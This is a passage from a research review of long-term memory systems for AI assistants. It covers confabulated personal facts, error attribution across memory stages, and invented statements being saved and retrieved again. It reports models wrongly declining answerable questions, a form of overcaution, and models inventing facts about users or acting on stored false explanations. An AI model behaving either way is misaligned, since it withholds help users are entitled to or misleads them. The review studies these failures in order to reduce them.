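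The last way a model can reach an invented answer is through a chain of unsupported inferences. Suppose the user asks whether they prefer remote work, and the search returns only a remark that commuting takes time. The model infers that the user dislikes commuting and therefore strongly prefers working from home. Each step sounds reasonable, but the user didn't state a preference. Asking a model to reason before it answers won't necessarily prevent this. Setiawan found that adding step-by-step reasoning to the instruction to abstain made little difference when the text was misleading.

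These routes were rare in the errors that Ha and colleagues analyzed. When a system answered an unanswerable question, they attributed the error to the earlier stage, when the system writes its memories, in 97.7% of cases. But their procedure first checks whether anything in the memory store, even something loosely related, could have led to the answer. It would therefore attribute "You took up pottery" to the memory-writing stage even if the system had saved the gift chat word for word.

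*Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of general knowledge entering a reply. The study tested open-source voice assistants on questions about earlier parts of the same conversation. In one conversation, the user says that the state rock song of Oklahoma is "Do You Realize?" by the Flaming Lips. When the user later asks which song they had mentioned, the model answers "Oklahoma!" and adds that Jimmy Rogers wrote it and that it became the state song in 1971. The conversation does not mention that song, the writer or the date. According to Kim and colleagues, the state anthem is called "Oklahoma!", but it has no connection to Rogers or 1971.

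This reply resembles the altered pottery case, in which the user had mentioned birdwatching, because the correct answer was in the conversation. It shows that a model can add invented details to a wrong answer, but not how often models do so when the evidence is absent. Kim and colleagues also tested adding a single past remark to the prompt. An unrelated remark lowered the average score of all four models they tested. Lyra's score, for example, fell from 2.83 to 1.96 on a five-point scale with an unrelated remark, but rose to 3.44 with the correct one. These scores don't separate invented answers from replies such as "I don't remember that", which the researchers also observed.

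In another of their examples, the assistant had said that a film in the *Avengers* series was the first shot in digital IMAX, and later mentioned that *The Lion King* had been dubbed into Zulu. When the user asked which film had been first, the assistant named *The Lion King* and said it came out in 1994. It had combined a distractor, the title from the unrelated remark about dubbing, with general knowledge from its training, the release year.

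## Which stage causes the wrong answers

A memory system can produce an invented answer when it stores something false, when the search misses the evidence, or when the answer model misuses what the search returned. Researchers have tried to measure how often each stage causes the error, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they decide which stage caused an error.

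### False answers and omissions in HaluMem

Chen and colleagues ran six memory systems on HaluMem, which tests extraction, updating and answering separately. For the answering test, GPT-4o wrote each reply, usually from 20 retrieved memories, and then graded it as correct, hallucinated or omitted. The standard histories average about 160,000 tokens per user. The long ones add unrelated exchanges, such as factual questions and math problems, to reach about a million.

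| System | Standard: correct | Standard: hallucinated | Standard: omitted | Long: correct | Long: hallucinated | Long: omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 64.4% | 16.6% | 19.0% |
| Zep | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% | 50.2% | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| Mem0-Graph | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| Supermemory | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
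| Mem0 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.6% |
| Memobase | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 33.6% | 29.5% | 37.0% |

MemOS did best, but seven of the nine people who wrote the HaluMem paper also co-wrote the paper that introduced MemOS. The conditions were also unequal. Each system used a prompt from its own developers, and the prompts for MemOS and Supermemory let the model use general knowledge to complete a memory. Memobase, which did worst, could return at most 500 tokens of text. All the prompts asked for a specific answer of no more than about six words, and none explicitly allowed the model to decline.

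The hallucination rate includes both invented answers to unanswerable questions and wrong answers to questions that the history does answer. About 46% of the questions ask about something never mentioned or contain a false premise, and the systems did comparatively well on those.

On the long histories, Mem0 extracted only 3% of the facts it should have, down from 43% on the standard histories. Its omissions nearly doubled, but its hallucination rate fell slightly, so losing evidence mostly made Mem0 decline to answer. It also stored far fewer memories overall (about 2,400, down from 16,300), which left less text to mislead the answer model.

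Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating lead to errors in the answers. Systems that extracted more facts tended to answer better, but the comparison covers only six systems with different prompts, and it does not show which stage caused each wrong answer.

### Thirteen systems with nothing to find

Long and colleagues separate the unanswerable questions from the rest in MemTrace, which they built from HaluMem's standard histories. Of the 13 systems they tested, three are language models that read the whole history, and the other ten pass what they retrieve to GPT-4o-mini. The table shows nine of the 13.

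| System | Unanswerable: hallucinated | False premise: corrected | False premise: abstained | False premise: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 14.6% | 82.5% | 2.7% |
| AMem | 2.6% | 20.1% | 78.3% | 1.1% |
| MIRIX | 2.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain search (OpenAI embeddings) | 3.6% | 68.3% | 25.9% | 6.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, full history | 3.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 5.2% | 80.2% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
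| SimpleMem | 7.6% | 74.0% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| Mem-T | 8.6% | 73.0% | 18.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, full history | 10.4% | 88.6% | 8.4% | 3.9% |

The 13 systems hallucinated on between 0.7% and 10.4% of unanswerable questions. The highest rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 21.3%. These rates are evidence against a strong version of the claim that distractors cause confabulation. With no evidence to find, the systems that searched could return only irrelevant or, at best, related text, and GPT-4o-mini still rarely invented an answer. But Long and colleagues did not select questions for which the history held a near miss like the gift chat, so the rate for such cases could be higher.

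Mem0 abstained on 99.3% of the unanswerable questions but corrected only 14.6% of the false premises. It usually abstained on those too, even though the history contained the correction. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with images. Mem0 had the highest score on questions it should refuse (97.3%) but the lowest overall (52.1%). A system can therefore score well on unanswerable questions by declining too often.

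Mem0's low score on false premises depends heavily on the answer model. When Long and colleagues gave the same memories to Gemini-3-Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini, the score rose from 14.6% to 59.8%. They also checked 40 false-premise questions about one user and found a highly relevant fact among Mem0's top three results for 32 of them. So for most of those questions, the useful memory was in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini failed to use it.

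The prompt matters as well. According to the main text of the MemTrace paper, the ten systems shared one answer prompt, but an appendix replaces the prompts of four of them with a "unified" one, so those four must have used different prompts in the main test. With the unified prompt, SimpleMem's abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 28.7% to 95.9%, while its score on false premises fell from 74.0% to 63.4%. HippoRAG-v2's abstention rose from 57.5% to 96.5%, and its score on false premises fell from 80.2% to 33.8%. Some of the low abstention figures are misleading because a reply could count as correct without counting as an abstention. Qwen3.5-35B gave acceptable replies to 89.6% of the unanswerable questions, but only 24.8% of its replies counted as abstentions.

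In another test with three users, Long and colleagues showed the answer model the similarity score of each memory that Mem0 retrieved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on false premises from 13.3% to 26.3%, but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 88.7% to 68.8%. Gemini-3-Flash may have treated a high score as a sign that the memory answered the question, although the score measures only how closely the memory resembles the question.

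### Partial evidence and wrong answers

The plain search system in MemTrace did far worse on questions about how a fact had changed over time. Late in the histories, it hallucinated on 71.3% of these questions and abstained on only 8.9%. It hallucinated on 3.4% of unanswerable questions and 7.0% of questions with false premises. The search and the answer model were the same for all three types, so the difference must come from the questions and what the search found for them.

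Answering such a question requires several memories in the right order. If a user lived in Leeds, then York, then Hull, and the search returns only Leeds and Hull, the model can easily give an account that sounds complete but leaves out York. The 71.3% hallucination rate probably includes mistakes like this as well as pure invention. Still, it suggests that a model is more likely to give a false answer when it has partial evidence than when it has none.

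The models that read the whole history also did badly on these questions. Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy fell from 49.0% early in the histories to 6.7% late in them. Search cannot have caused this drop, because this system does not use it. The growing amount of other text probably contributed, although later questions may also involve more changes.

### Evidence within reach

To separate search failures from other failures, Long and colleagues ran a simple search over the original sessions for each of 300 questions, with an OpenAI embedding model. They then checked whether this search found the session containing the evidence and whether the memory system's original answer was correct.

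The search missed the evidence session for 21 questions and reached it for the other 279. The system answered 220 of those 279 questions incorrectly and 59 correctly. Long and colleagues conclude that unused evidence causes about ten times as many failures as unreachable evidence. Across the 13 systems, the share of wrong answers among the 279 questions ranged from 69.2% for HippoRAG-v2 to 88.2% for MIRIX.

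A session counts as "reached" if the separate search found it, even if the memory system being tested did not. Mem0, for example, searches extracted facts. If it had never stored the relevant fact, the separate search could still find the original session, and the error would count as a failure to use evidence. Even when a long session is reached, the text that a system passes to its answer model may not include the relevant sentence. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the tenfold ratio depends on the retriever.

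The objection doesn't apply to the three models that read the whole history, because the evidence was in their prompts. They still failed on 80% to 83% of the 279 questions. That range is too high to take as an everyday failure rate, because the sample seems harder than the benchmark as a whole. The plain search system scored 33.4% overall even late in the histories, but only 59 of the 300 sampled answers (19.7%) were correct.

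Long and colleagues took the questions that each system had failed despite reachable evidence and gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence directly. It answered 80% to 84% of them correctly, so most of the questions were answerable. But the test also removed all other text, so it can't distinguish a system that lost the fact from a model that was distracted by other text. The failures include abstentions as well as false answers, and every question had evidence to find. The test therefore provides little information about confabulation when the evidence is absent.

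### How the rules assign blame

Ha and colleagues reached a different conclusion about LoCoMo. They sampled 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems and attributed each one to the earliest stage that had failed. By that rule, writing errors caused 97.7% of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, and retrieval errors caused 63.8% of the wrong answers to answerable questions.

The first figure is almost inevitable, because their procedure counts a wrong answer as a writing error whenever anything in the memory store could have led to it. Retrieved memories come from the store, so this normally includes answers based on a retrieved distractor. The 97.7% is therefore just as compatible with accurate memories misleading the answer model as with false memories doing so.

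The 63.8% covers more than evidence the search missed. Ha and colleagues' retrieval errors also include cases where the correct memory was in the prompt but a less relevant one misled the model. In their example, the search returns "User prefers Python" along with "User's team uses Java at work", and the model answers "Java". In Long and colleagues' replay, such an error would normally count as unused evidence.

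In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of storing LoCoMo's conversations with three ways of searching them, and had GPT-5-mini answer the 1,540 ordinary questions. Depending on the combination, retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, and failures to use a relevant retrieved memory for only 4% to 8%. However, the retrieval failures included cases where the stored memories lacked the necessary detail, which Ha and colleagues would call writing errors.

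Jiang and colleagues tested the stages more directly by replacing one stage's output with a correct version and checking whether the answer became correct. They traced 394 of one system's 467 failures on Mem-Gallery to a particular stage. Of these, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating, which leaves 38% for the answer stage. They classify an invented reply to an unanswerable question as an answer-stage failure, but if a distractor causes a wrong reply even though the evidence is present, they classify it as a retrieval failure.

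The table shows the results of applying the four sets of rules to the reply "You took up pottery", assuming that Long and colleagues' separate search would find the birdwatching session in the three altered cases.

| Rules | Original case: no hobby in the history, gift chat retrieved | Altered case: birdwatching stored but not retrieved | Altered case: birdwatching and gift chat both retrieved | Altered case: extraction dropped birdwatching |
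|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Not in the replay | Evidence use | Evidence use | Evidence use |
| Ha and colleagues | Writing | Retrieval | Retrieval | Writing |
| Yuan and colleagues | Not tested | Retrieval | Evidence use | Retrieval |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answering | Retrieval | Retrieval | Writing |

In the last column, the same lost fact counts as a failure of evidence use, writing or retrieval, depending on who classifies it. The original case has only two labels, writing and answering, even though the search put the gift chat in the prompt. So none of these percentages can simply be read as the share of confabulations that distractors cause.

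### Where the results still disagree

The rules do not fully explain why the results differ. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini usually used relevant memories when it received them, whereas the models in MemTrace that read the whole history often failed even though it contained the evidence. One likely reason is the length of the text, since Yuan and colleagues gave the model only five retrieved items, while the full MemTrace histories average about 160,000 tokens. Some MemTrace questions also require tracing a series of changes, and the two studies used different answer models.

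*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests agents that must use remembered details to fill in the settings of software tools. It reports that missed evidence was the largest type of failure even for strong memory systems, but that the stronger systems had a larger share of failures in which the agent retrieved the evidence and did not use it. As search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will tend to occur after the search step, which could reconcile some of the results.

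Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya conclude that scaling up retrieval is not enough, because their system sometimes invented an answer when the correct one was already in the prompt. More evidence would not fix these errors, but retrieving fewer irrelevant passages might, since a distractor can cause an error even when the answer is present, as the third case in the table shows.

### Adding distractors on purpose

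Yuan and colleagues' results give some indication of how much harm ordinary distractors do. Although only 25.5% of the items their plain search system retrieved were relevant, GPT-5-mini answered 77.9% of the questions correctly and failed to use a relevant memory on only 5.4%. It did so even though the prompt told it to try its best when the memories were insufficient, which could encourage guessing. But they excluded the unanswerable questions, where guessing does the most harm.

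To test distraction, Jiang and colleagues started with questions that a system built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly. They kept the evidence in the prompt and added two memories, the most similar to the question among those ranked just too low for the search to return. In a control, they added the two least similar memories instead.

Across 320 trials, the model answered wrongly 8% of the time in both conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer errors to 4 more, so a large effect is unlikely. When the evidence itself was pushed out of the results, 45% of the answers were wrong. However, this test had no control, and some of the answers counted as wrong may have been abstentions.

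The result seems to conflict with Amiraz and colleagues' finding that a hard distractor lowers accuracy by 6 to 12 points even when the prompt also contains the evidence, but the two groups chose their distractors differently. Amiraz and colleagues used passages that had already misled a model. Jiang and colleagues took questions that the system could already answer and added memories that the search had ranked below those already in the prompt. These memories are probably more like Amiraz and colleagues' weak distractors, which did much less harm.

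These tests suggest that ordinary distractors do little harm when the evidence is present and the prompt is short. They don't show what happens when the evidence is absent. A direct test would use unanswerable questions and replace a near miss, such as the gift chat, with an unrelated memory, while keeping the store, prompt and answer model the same. None of these studies ran this test in a full memory system.

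### Do current models abstain?

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old by late 2026, wrote many of the answers in these studies. Newer models often have the opposite fault of declining to answer when the history contains the answer. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with text and images, reports how many answerable questions each model attempted and how accurate those attempts were. Multiplying the two gives the shares below.

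| Model | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 46.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 33.2% | 46.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 54.7% | 33.0% |

Qwen3.5-122B answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.4, but gave almost twice as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful a false statement is compared with an unnecessary refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even more cautious on two types of question, declining about 55% of them, and was right about 63% of the time when it answered.

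Most models attempted more questions with histories of 128,000 tokens than with 32,000, even though their accuracy was lower. The longer histories therefore seem to have made them less cautious, which fits the idea that additional text encourages models to answer. These questions were answerable, however.

The refusal questions in *MemLens* may be too easy to test the opposite error. Jiang and colleagues compared systems built on small Qwen models, using a subset of the benchmark with 32,000-token histories, and every system answered all the refusal questions correctly.

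*DyadMem* (2026) tested how well 20 models remember users and found large differences between recent models. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrongly declined to answer 42.1% of questions, compared with 9.2% for Kimi-K3. These abstentions lowered Gemini's overall score to 43.1, below the 47.9 of the much older GPT-4o-mini. Gemini also had fewer "ungrounded-correct" answers, at 4.0% against 7.9% for Kimi-K3. These appear to be correct answers that the recalled memories did not support, such as lucky guesses. The much smaller Qwen3-4B had a rate of 27.4%, and only 4.9% of the memories it recalled were relevant. Irrelevant memories may have led it to guess more, but a weak model might also guess more whatever it recalls.

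None of these scores measures how often a current model invents a personal fact when the search returns only a near miss, and overall accuracy can't stand in for that rate. *VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory for spoken conversations, found almost no relationship between how models ranked on answerable questions and how they ranked on recognizing unanswerable ones (a rank correlation of −0.02, where 1 means identical rankings). The models were worst at recognizing unanswerable questions when the questions depended on who was speaking. The pottery question similarly requires distinguishing the user from their sister, though in text the clue is in the words rather than the voice.

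## How invented facts are stored and retrieved again

An invented answer can outlast the conversation in which it appears. Suppose the user in the original pottery case reads "You took up pottery", doesn't object, and changes the subject. The system processes that session like any other, and its extractor saves "user took up pottery in the spring". A month later, the user asks for ideas for a free weekend. The search returns the saved fact, and the assistant replies, "Since you took up pottery in the spring, you could book some studio time", which the system may also save.

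The memory store now holds three items about pottery: the gift chat and two records of the assistant's mistake. If the user asks the hobby question again, the two records will probably rank above the gift chat, because they describe the user taking up an activity. The retrieved text now fully answers the question, and the two records seem to support each other, although both come from the same guess. A careful model that would have abstained given only the gift chat now has good reason to answer "pottery".

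### Saving the assistant's own words

This loop depends on the system saving something the assistant said. According to *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), Mem0's older version often ignored the assistant's statements, while the April 2026 version stores them "with equal weight". The change is useful because an assistant that has booked a flight for March 3 should remember doing so. On LongMemEval questions about what the assistant had said, the score rose from 46.4% to 98.2%. But the same rule would also save an invented statement such as "You took up pottery".

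Mem0's new version only adds facts, because overwriting them sometimes erased useful information. If the user later says "I've never done pottery", both statements stay in the store. On BEAM, a benchmark with very long histories, the new version scored lowest at one million tokens on resolving contradictions (35.7%) and abstention (52.5%). Mem0 gives no scores for the older version in these categories, so it's unclear whether the change made either problem worse.

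HaluMem directly tests whether systems save an assistant's false statements. In some sessions, the simulated assistant mentions something false about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. The table shows how many of these statements each system ignored, the share of the annotated facts it saved (recall), and the accuracy of everything it saved. The long histories add irrelevant dialogue to the standard ones.

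| System | Standard: recall | Standard: false statements ignored | Standard: accuracy | Long: recall | Long: false statements ignored | Long: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 3.2% | 87.7% | 46.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 55.7% | 61.9% | 2.2% | 88.4% | 41.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 32.3% | 6.2% | 85.4% | 25.6% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 59.6% | 81.9% | 28.9% | 43.8% |
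| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 60.8% | 53.0% | 36.9% | 29.7% |

The systems that saved the fewest false statements also saved the fewest real facts, so they seem to have avoided false statements more because they saved little than because they could distinguish them from facts. MemOS, which had the best recall, saved more than half of the false statements.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant says it remembers that friends named Linda and Mark supported the user. The user thanks it and mentions "Linda and Joseph". The system then stores the assistant's false recollection, Mark, instead of Joseph, the name the user had just given.

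*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a similar fault in two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

### Facts that writing loses

The extractor can also lose some of what the user said. In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) joined LongMemEval sessions to make longer ones. As the sessions grew, Mem0 saved fewer memories and less text overall, lost more of the evidence, and answered less accurately. Ordinary benchmark scores may understate this loss, because LongMemEval sessions average about 2,100 tokens, while Cai and colleagues cite an average of more than 5,400 tokens per request in real use.

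HaluMem's long histories had a similar effect on Mem0, but not on every system. Supermemory saved more than three times as many memories from them as from the standard histories, and the accuracy of its memories fell by about half.

Lost facts mostly lead to omissions, but losing a qualification, such as "for my sister" in the gift chat, can create a false answer.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested a related loss in *Recalling Too Well*. They simulated chats in which a user expressed a misconception, and later asked a model a question that the misconception would lead it to answer wrongly. They counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer on questions it got right without any chat history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it read the full chat and 41.2% of the time when it read the memories Mem0 had extracted. On science and medical questions,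 the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to extraction that keeps the user's mistaken claim but drops the context that corrects it. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the claim (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. These errors concern the user's opinions and beliefs, not invented facts about the user, but they show how a stored claim can mislead when its context is missing.

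One proposed remedy is to include the assistant's turns in the memory, which would preserve its corrections but could also preserve facts it invented. A system that saves these turns therefore needs to record who said what.

### Facts that writing adds

Ha and colleagues' rules traced nearly all answers to unanswerable questions to the writing stage. The researchers give a hypothetical example of an unsupported addition, in which a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system turns this one person's experience into a general fact, storing "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches", and omits a warning that the drug can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. When the user later has a headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen, the stored sentence looks like a direct answer.

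In HaluMem, no system's saved memories were more than 62% accurate, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a high proportion of hallucinations. In the standard histories, memories that matched an annotated fact were 86% to 92% accurate. The totals imply that each system's other memories, at least a third of what it saved, were only about 4% to 15% accurate, so most of the errors were in this additional material. GPT-4o assigned these scores, and a low score can reflect a distorted detail as well as a pure invention.

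### Guesses about the user

Some of this additional material may be guesswork. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for six pieces of personalized writing. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes. Grounded claims restate what the person said, and reasonable ones go one common-sense step further. Stereotyped claims rely on the person's group or job, and fabricated ones have no basis. The over-inference rate is

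(stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. It varied more by task. It was 27.0% for choosing a birthday gift, where a model can use a stated interest such as rock climbing, and 57.8% for describing the person's apartment (the abstract gives 59%).

The higher figure is weak evidence of what a model believes, because nobody could describe an unseen apartment without making something up. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and give the evidence, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. A made-up description does more harm if the system saves "lives in a modern apartment" and later treats it as something the user said.

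In a small pilot on how such inferences build up, the models updated a memory profile after each of eight rounds of conversation with two invented users. For 9 of the 12 models, the number of inferred attributes grew at a roughly steady rate of about 5 to 15 per round. GPT-5.5 went from an average of 18.5 attributes to 125.

The five models that accumulated attributes fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of them between rounds. Kimi-K2.5 and the two Gemini models removed 11% to 17%, while Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano removed 70% to 82%. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept the attribute "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

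These figures overstate the problem because the prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, and because the totals count all inferences, including reasonable ones. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them received the same instruction.

A model could check its own claims before saving them, but these self-checks are a poor basis for choosing between models. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% of them that way. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Within a single model, the self-checks were still moderately useful for finding the replies with the most unsupported claims.

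### How copies crowd out a correction

If the user corrects a false memory, the system may still retrieve a copy of it instead of the correction. Li, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), using 190 questions and four memory systems. For each question, they planted a wrong answer taken from a different question and compared three histories. In the first, the system stored the wrong answer once. In the second, it also retrieved that answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a new record repeating the answer after each of the six retrievals. The researchers then added the same verified correction to all three histories.

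To measure how much of the search results the old answer occupied, they calculated an echo density:

ED = Σ w_r b_r s_r / Σ w_r, where w_r = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

Here r is a result's rank, and b_r is 1 if the result descends from the planted answer and 0 otherwise. s_r is the result's similarity to the planted record, and w_r is a weight that gives higher-ranked results more influence. If the planted record is first among four results and the others are unrelated, the density is 1 / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43), or about 0.39. The table gives the range across the four systems, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the answer model.

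| History | Density before correction | Gave the old answer after correction | Correct after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved six times | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98.4% |
| Retrieved and saved six times | 0.93 | 19.5–23.2% | 64.2–68.4% |

Retrieval alone did no harm, so the saved copies must have caused the drop in accuracy. In one case, the question was "What was my last name before I changed it?", the planted answer was "20", and the correction was "Johnson". All five search results were copies of "20", and the model answered "20". Across the four systems, more than a third of the wrong answers did not repeat the planted answer, and some of these may have been abstentions.

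Li and colleagues then ran 30 more queries without saving anything, and the density stayed between about 0.65 and 0.69. So the copies don't lose their advantage by themselves, but this isn't surprising, because the queries didn't change the store. The 30 queries also don't correspond to any particular length of time.

The copies were unusually easy to retrieve because each one repeated the question word for word, followed by the wrong answer. A real assistant would probably save something shorter and more varied. All six copies remained in every system, and three of the four systems had identical densities after the correction. This suggests that the systems' own rules for merging duplicates had little effect on the test.

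### Tracking where a memory came from

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that labels each record with its original source and the record it came from. Before the answer model sees the results, the system keeps at most one record from each source. It then excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, though they remain in storage. Finally, it tells the model to prefer verified facts and checks the draft answer against them.

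With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% and reduced the share of old answers from 10.6% to 2.8%. With Kimi K2.6, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 91.6%. DeepSeek's starting accuracy is higher here than in the table because it matches an average of the histories with and without saved copies.

Tests of the separate parts show that tracking origins kept the old answer out, but the model still needed a source for the right answer. Keeping one record per source lowered DeepSeek's accuracy to 65.1%, because it could also remove useful text. Excluding replaced records reduced old answers to 1.0% but left accuracy at 82.0%. Using both steps gave an accuracy of 63.7%, and adding the verified evidence raised this to 91.2%.

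The remedy lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2% when the correction was missing or unreliable, and from 78.5% to 69.0% in a travel-planning test where the models had not been repeating old answers.

In the pottery case, there is no correction until the user notices the mistake. Keeping one record per source would reduce the two false records to one, but the claim that the user took up pottery would remain. The record's label would have to show that the source was the assistant's own reply. Sun and colleagues recommend labels that mark a memory as stated by the user, inferred from linked evidence, or generated without evidence.

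### What ordinary use shows

Most of these experiments used deliberate errors. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers and scripted the copies, and HaluMem's simulated assistant made false statements by design. The results show what can happen once a false memory exists, but not how often real conversations produce one.

The largest samples from ordinary use come from ChatGPT. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 saved memories from 80 users who had donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. Users therefore rarely decided what to save.

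However, Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the saved memories were directly grounded in what users had written. Some of the other 16% could be sensible inferences rather than errors. The 84% figure looks better than HaluMem's accuracy figures, but the two studies used different measures and systems. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT's list of saved memories, not the background process that now synthesizes its memory.

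A blog post, *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* (2026), gives a second-hand account of a Mem0 user who accumulated 10,134 memories in 32 days. A manual cleanup left 224, of which 38 were unchanged. Many of the discarded memories may have been trivial or outdated rather than false.

None of these studies tracked whether an assistant's invented reply was saved to a real user's memory store and then retrieved for a later answer, so it is unknown how often this happens. The closest natural examples come from agents that attempt a task repeatedly and save their own explanations of what went wrong. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule inferred from one attempt can shape later attempts, which the agent then summarizes into new memories.

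*Honest Lying* (2026) reports that agents stored false explanations, acted on them despite contrary evidence, and reinforced them in later explanations. When a program instead extracted the signs of failure from the record of each attempt, the share of explanations that mentioned the correct object rose from 0% to 86%.

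## Changing what is retrieved

Tracking the source of each memory helps when the store contains something false, but in the original pottery case the assistant can invent a hobby even if every stored chat is accurate. A developer can try to prevent this before the answer model reads anything, by changing which items the search returns, how many it returns, or how much of each one. Any of these changes can affect how often the assistant answers answerable questions correctly and how often it correctly abstains on unanswerable ones, but many retrieval studies measure only the first.

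### Reranking the results

Rishabh Sharma and Rishika Lall measured both in *When Does Selection Replace Extraction*. They stored LoCoMo's conversations verbatim, turn by turn. For each question, a similarity search picked a shortlist of 30 turns, and GPT-4o mini answered from the first three or the first twenty. In two other versions, a reranker reordered the shortlist before GPT-4o mini answered. The rerankers were GPT-4o mini itself and Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. They asked Jev whether each turn would help answer the question, and told it to say no if the turn "is off-topic or only shares a keyword".

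The table gives accuracy on 778 ordinary questions and correct abstention on 209 adversarial ones, which ask about something true of one speaker as if it were true of the other. The last two rows are Mem0 and the researchers' own engram v2, which both search extracted facts; engram v2 also uses Jev as its reranker.

| System | Accuracy, k = 3 | Abstention, k = 3 | Accuracy, k = 20 | Abstention, k = 20 |
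|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 59.9% | 63.6% | 76.1% | 47.8% |
| Reranked by Jev | 77.2% | 54.1% | 77.6% | 49.3% |
| Reranked by GPT-4o mini | 77.6% | 48.8% | 78.0% | 53.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.5% | 59.8% | 78.7% | 53.6% |
| engram v2 | 77.5% | 59.8% | 82.4% | 52.2% |

With three items, Jev raised accuracy by 17.4 points but lowered correct abstention by 9.5 points. GPT-4o mini was slightly more accurate than Jev but lowered correct abstention by 14.8 points. Sharma and Lall think relevant-looking text makes the answer model less likely to answer that something was never mentioned. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding that rerankers tend to pick the more distracting passages.

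With twenty items, the two rerankers beat plain search on abstention by only 3 and 11 questions out of 209, which could be chance. Their prompts were also shorter, averaging 496 and 456 tokens against 826 for plain search. They included the turns that the reranker judged relevant plus the ten most similar ones, which often came to fewer than twenty. The shorter text may therefore explain the difference as well as the new order does.

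The accuracy gain at three items is the firmer result, because Sharma and Lall registered that test before running it. The abstention analysis was exploratory, but its result also held on four other LoCoMo conversations, where abstention was 54.2% with Jev and 65.3% without. LongMemEval's 30 unanswerable questions add little evidence, because plain search and Jev tied at 43.3% with three items and differed by only two questions with twenty. In An (2026), *Fidelity Before Structure*, plain search abstained correctly on 70.0% of the same 30 questions, both with and without a reranker.

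Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Let u again be the share of such questions, G the gain in accuracy on the others, and L the loss in correct abstention. Reranking raises the overall score when (1 − u)G is greater than uL, which means

u < G / (G + L)

For Jev with three items, this is 17.4 / 26.9, or about 65%. If one question in ten is unanswerable, plain search is better only if a developer considers each lost abstention more than 16 times as important as each correct answer gained. That weighting may be reasonable for a medical assistant, but probably not for one that recommends films.

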